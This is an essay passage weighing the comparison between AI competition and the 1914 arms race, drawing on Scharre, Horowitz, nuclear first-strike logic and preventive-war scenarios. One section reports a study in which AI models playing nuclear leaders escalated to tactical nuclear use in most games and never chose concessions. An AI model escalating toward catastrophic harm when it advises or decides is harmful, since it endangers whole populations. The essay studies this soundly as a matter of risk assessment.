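Niall Ferguson still wants arms control. He sees "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. His argument relies more on fear than on budgets. He compares the present to 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Chinese leaders can see that American companies have models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, that find serious flaws in widely used software. They can also read Anthropic's advice that the United States should secure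 a lead of 12 to 24 months. Ferguson worries that they might respond by taking control of Taiwan's chip industry before the gap widens.

Mythos shows a weakness in Scharre's use of military budgets. Anthropic, a commercial company, developed it, but its ability to find flaws has obvious military uses. By one estimate, American investment in AI will exceed $700 billion in 2026, as much as the Pentagon budget in Scharre's calculation. If that money counts as military spending, it is growing easily fast enough for an arms race. But the companies are spending it mainly to win customers, so the build-up would not meet Wallace's condition that rivalry between states must drive it. Scharre makes a similar point about private investment. AI competition is probably best described as a commercial race that produces military capabilities, alongside a security dilemma between the United States and China.

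### The essay's part in the debate

Horowitz himself soon had doubts about the phrase "arms race". In *Policy Roundtable* (2020), he, Kahn and colleagues called it "potentially inappropriate" for AI and pointed out that nobody would speak of an "electricity arms race". Horowitz had compared AI to electricity, among other things, in his 2018 essay. The roundtable grew out of a conference at the University of Pennsylvania, where nearly 88 percent of participants thought an arms race over military AI was somewhat or very likely within 15 years.

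The essay seems to have had little direct influence on any of this. The notes to the roundtable cite Horowitz's longer article of May 2018 but not the essay. Its clearest use is still Tepperman's letter in the same issue of Foreign Policy, and he drew on it for the role of private companies, not for the 1914 analogy. People who compare AI to electricity did not necessarily get the idea from Horowitz, since Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine, had made the comparison in 2014.

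## Speed, accidents and the comparison with 1914

People who compare military AI with 1914 usually worry about a war that nobody wants. AI could contribute to one in two ways. Governments that fear falling behind may field unreliable systems, mostly over years of peacetime. Or the systems may work well but act so quickly that leaders in a crisis have no time to think. Better testing would reduce the danger from unreliable systems, but it would not give leaders more time.

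### Rushing and machine speed

In *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay for Foreign Affairs, Scharre argued that believing in an AI race was more dangerous for countries than losing one, because the belief would lead all of them to rush unsafe systems into use. It could have this effect on a country even if its rivals were not racing. So two years later, Scharre could deny that AI competition was an arms race and still consider it dangerous.

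In the dreadnought era, crews on some British battlecruisers put speed ahead of safety. To fire faster, they kept extra propellant near the guns and left open the doors meant to stop a fire from spreading. Three of the ships blew up at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, killing more than 3,300 men, and many historians blame these habits.

Scharre's earlier essay, *A Million Mistakes a Second*, is about systems that act faster than people can. A force that reacts faster has an advantage, so each side has a reason to leave more decisions to machines. Chinese military academics have speculated about a "battlefield singularity", when combat moves too fast for humans to make the decisions. If one side's drones then fired by mistake, the other side's might fire back before any officer found out what had happened. But Scharre told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that it might take several decades for war to reach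 the limits of human speed.

A year after his Foreign Policy essay, Horowitz argued in *When Speed Kills* (2019), an article for the Journal of Strategic Studies, that autonomous weapons could make a country more effective in war but also make crises more dangerous. Countries that expect to lose quickly if attacked have more reason to attack first.

### When striking first looks better

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a government in a crisis believes that striking first would cost it 40, in whatever units it uses to count losses, and that being struck first would cost it 100. If it waits and no attack comes, it loses nothing. With p as the chance that the rival will attack, waiting has an expected cost of 100p, so striking looks better if

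100p > 40

or in other words if p is above 40 percent. The threshold is the cost of striking first divided by the cost of being struck first.

| Situation | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck first | Striking looks better when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Surprise attacks do more damage | 40 | 200 | 20% |
| Secure retaliation | 40 | 50 | 80% |

Secure retaliation, or second-strike capability, is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. It lowers the cost of being struck first because the attacker cannot disarm the victim and then dictate terms. The table understates its value because a rival's ability to retaliate also raises the cost of striking first. If both costs were 100, no amount of fear would make striking first look better.

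Each government also knows that its rival is making a similar calculation. When one side's threshold falls, the other has more reason to expect an attack, so its estimate of p rises. The economist Thomas Schelling described this mutual fear of surprise attack in 1960. In a real crisis, officials would have to estimate p, partly from the output of machines that can be wrong.

### Horowitz on AI and nuclear weapons

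In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses the incident to explain what AI could change. An AI system might detect real launches sooner, but developers would have to train it on simulated attacks for lack of real ones, and an enemy might hack or deceive it. An officer who trusted it more than Petrov trusted his system might report a false alarm as a real attack. This would be automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and stop looking for its errors.

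Horowitz expects the danger to change as armed forces gain experience. Automation bias is most likely at first, when people tend to think a new technology works better than it does. After some accidents and disappointments, they may trust it too little, even though it has improved. He calls this a trust gap and gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loaders that already worked well. Trust gaps are also risky, because officers might ignore a good system that could have exposed a false alarm. Eventually, people's expectations should match the technology's performance.

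Horowitz's evidence for automation bias is mostly good. In experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people who monitored a task with a reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when fully accurate indicators contradicted it. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft after trusting the system's identification. The Air France crash of 2009 is a weaker example. Horowitz writes that the pilots trusted the autopilot over their own judgement, but the autopilot had switched off about four minutes before the plane hit the sea.

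Armed forces may not reach the stage where their trust in a system matches its performance. Reaching it takes experience with the system, but AI models change every few months. If the Pentagon adopted new models within 30 days of release, as Sankar wants, officers might never use one long enough to learn its faults.

Horowitz thinks that how much risk a government takes with AI and nuclear weapons depends mainly on how confident it is in its second-strike capability. The United States has submarines that are very hard to find, so it can safely keep people in charge, and in 2022 it promised to do so for all actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. North Korea or Pakistan might fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack and so be more tempted to automate. Autocrats may also like automation because soldiers can disobey.

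AI could undermine this confidence. If drones and sensors could track a country's mobile missile launchers and submarines, its leaders might decide to launch on warning, before incoming missiles landed, or to let local commanders fire without further orders. Very fast conventional warfare could lead them to the same decisions. Horowitz doubts that reliable tracking is near. A launcher can move after a drone finds it and before a missile arrives, and underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly.

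He also expects armed forces to be cautious, since they test their equipment, want weapons that work, and dislike giving up control over the most destructive ones. Faster detection of a launch could give leaders more time to think. The Soviet Perimeter system is a partial exception because, by most accounts, it could pass launch authority to local commanders if the general staff did not respond after an attack. But it fits his larger theory, since a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has the most reason to automate.

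Horowitz recommends confidence-building measures, which are less formal than arms control treaties, to reduce the danger. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. Horowitz suggests adding an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Countries would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy, so an accident would be less likely to look like an attack.

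Such an agreement would be hard to rely on in a crisis. Nobody can see from outside how autonomous a drone is, and a government that blames its software for an attack may be lying. Horowitz thinks such an agreement would work best in peacetime, and he credits the naval agreement with only a mild reduction in risk. The countries most tempted to automate launches also have the least reason to sign a promise to keep humans in control of them.

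### Simulated nuclear crises

Horowitz concedes that there is almost no evidence yet of how armed forces will combine AI with nuclear weapons. There is some evidence of how AI models behave when they make the decisions themselves. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

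Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and could not see the other's choice until both had moved. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that made them more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

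The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases happened when accidents escalated less extreme actions by GPT-5.2. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

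In games against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four that had no deadline, mostly because its opponents exploited its restraint, but won six of the eight that had one. Its typical peak on Payne's escalation scale, which runs to 1,000, rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Payne notes that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the scenarios may explain part of the change.

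The rules, however, rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action in a turn gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A model that was behind at the deadline was going to lose anyway, so it had little to lose from a nuclear attack, whereas a real leader would also have to consider the cities at risk. The games also left out the officers and advisers who can question an alarm, as Petrov did, or delay an order. There were only 21 games, and all three companies have since released newer models. The results are a good reason to test any model that advises commanders, with and without deadlines, but they are very weak evidence of how likely an army that uses AI is to start a war.

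### Attacking to stop a rival's AI

A government might also start a preventive war, attacking because it expects to be weaker later, even if it sees no immediate threat. In 2025 Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, asked Horowitz whether one country might strike another that was close to AGI.

Horowitz replied that China, for example, would attack the United States for this reason only if its leaders believed that AGI would arrive at a single moment and bring a sudden jump in power, that coming second would be worthless, and that they could see American progress clearly enough to know what to hit and when. He doubted all three conditions, and thought that even slight uncertainty would make trying to catch up a better choice than starting a war with a nuclear power.

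*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, also considers the speed of progress important. If AI improves gradually, the country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting, but an attack can look better if AI improves abruptly and gives the leader a decisive advantage.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over research that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might take such a risk again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. They also fear that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

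Horowitz makes a good case that a preventive strike would be a mistake. But a leader might still order one, because leaders act on what they believe about AGI, and American companies and officials keep telling them that a short lead could decide everything.

### Did timetables cause the war?

Historians have found both the fear of imminent attack and the fear of future weakness in 1914. The British historian A. J. P. Taylor popularised the timetable thesis in *War by Time-Table* (1969). He argued that governments mobilised to deter each other, and that their rigid railway plans then led to a war none of them had wanted.

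An episode on 1 August 1914 seems to support him. A misleading telegram from London convinced Kaiser Wilhelm that France might stay neutral, and he told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the staff's railway section, later published a book to show that the army could have done it.

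The political scientist Stephen Van Evera gave a broader explanation in 1984. He argued that Europe's soldiers and politicians belonged to a "cult of the offensive", greatly overrating the advantage of attacking even though machine guns, barbed wire and railways already favoured the defender. To leaders who believe that attackers usually win, a day's delay can seem fatal. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned his government on 31 July that each day of delay would mean giving up at least 15 kilometres of territory. In terms of the example above, governments exaggerated the harm of being struck first and so set their thresholds too low. The same belief made a rising rival more frightening, which strengthened the case for preventive war.

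The historian Marc Trachtenberg replied in an article in the winter of 1990–91 that politicians as well as generals knew that general mobilisation by Russia would almost certainly bring war with Germany. Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, told the tsar on 30 July that war had become unavoidable and that Russia had better prepare for it. On this reading, Russia mobilised because its leaders expected war. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was in less of a hurry than the timetable thesis suggests. He held back general mobilisation until Russia had ordered its own, so that Russia would look like the aggressor.

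Other historians put more of the responsibility on Germany. Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that its leaders had been willing to fight for dominance in Europe. A milder version is that they hoped for a diplomatic victory and knowingly risked a general war to get it. In December 1912 Moltke called for war "the sooner the better". In the spring of 1914 he told the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight before then. Bethmann Hollweg tried to restrain Austria-Hungary on the night of 29 July, but only after learning that Britain would probably join the war.

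The timetable thesis is the weakest of these explanations of why the war began, because Germany and Austria-Hungary had accepted the risk of a wider war weeks before the great armies mobilised. Timetables are more useful for explaining why the fighting reached Belgium so quickly and why mediators had so little time at the end of the crisis.

### What carries over to AI

Speed alone is a poor reason to compare AI with 1914. The July Crisis lasted 37 days, and the governments that wanted to avoid a general war had time to do more than they did.

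False beliefs about new weapons are a better reason to compare AI with 1914. Generals misjudged the machine gun even though they could buy and test it and had seen it used in the Russo-Japanese War. AI is harder to assess. Rendall and colleagues warn that rivals may disagree about how AI affects the balance of power, so both might go to war expecting to win. Fear of decline is another similarity. Moltke's worry about a rearmed Russia closely resembles the fear of a rival's AGI that Schneider asked about.

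The comparison with mobilisation is weaker. Calling up reservists took days and foreign observers could see it happening, whereas a military can turn on software in moments, possibly without any visible sign. A rival would then have no public step to react to, but it would also have no warning.

The threat of nuclear retaliation is the biggest difference between 1914 and today. German planners in 1914 expected to defeat France quickly and did not think that failure would mean the destruction of their cities. American and Chinese leaders know they could lose theirs within an hour. They would therefore be much harder to persuade that striking first was safe, even amid a cult of the offensive.

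This protection depends on second-strike forces surviving, or at least on leaders believing they would. In a thought experiment, Pruet and colleagues suppose that AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines had first gone to sea, researchers would have made a century of progress at the old rate. Faster research would not necessarily solve the problems of power and communication that Horowitz describes. But if submarines became easy to find, the comparison with 1914 would be much stronger.

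### The early Cold War as an alternative

Pruet and colleagues prefer a comparison with the first years of the Cold War, when powerful new technologies forced governments to rethink their security. That rethinking took decades of work, new academic disciplines and a good deal of luck. They want governments and AI companies to start similar work now. OpenAI would have an influential part in that work, but the paper's account of the history is sound.

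Niall Ferguson adds the Cuban missile crisis to his comparison with the American atomic monopoly, and warns of a coming "Taiwan Semiconductor Crisis". China could provoke it without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leaving the United States to decide whether to resist. He wants arms control to be the basis of a rapid détente.

The years of the American nuclear monopoly fit this scenario better than 1914 does. The Soviet Union was behind, and it spied on the American bomb programme and built its own bomb rather than attacking the United States to stop the programme. It also blockaded West Berlin in 1948, while only the United States had the bomb, and left the Americans to decide whether to fight their way in.

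Horowitz told ChinaTalk that looking for AI's equivalent of the nuclear weapon misses the point, because AI is a general-purpose technology. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, while the best public AI models lead by months. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, American aircraft picked up the radioactive debris within days, but a country that caught up in AI might leave no such trace.
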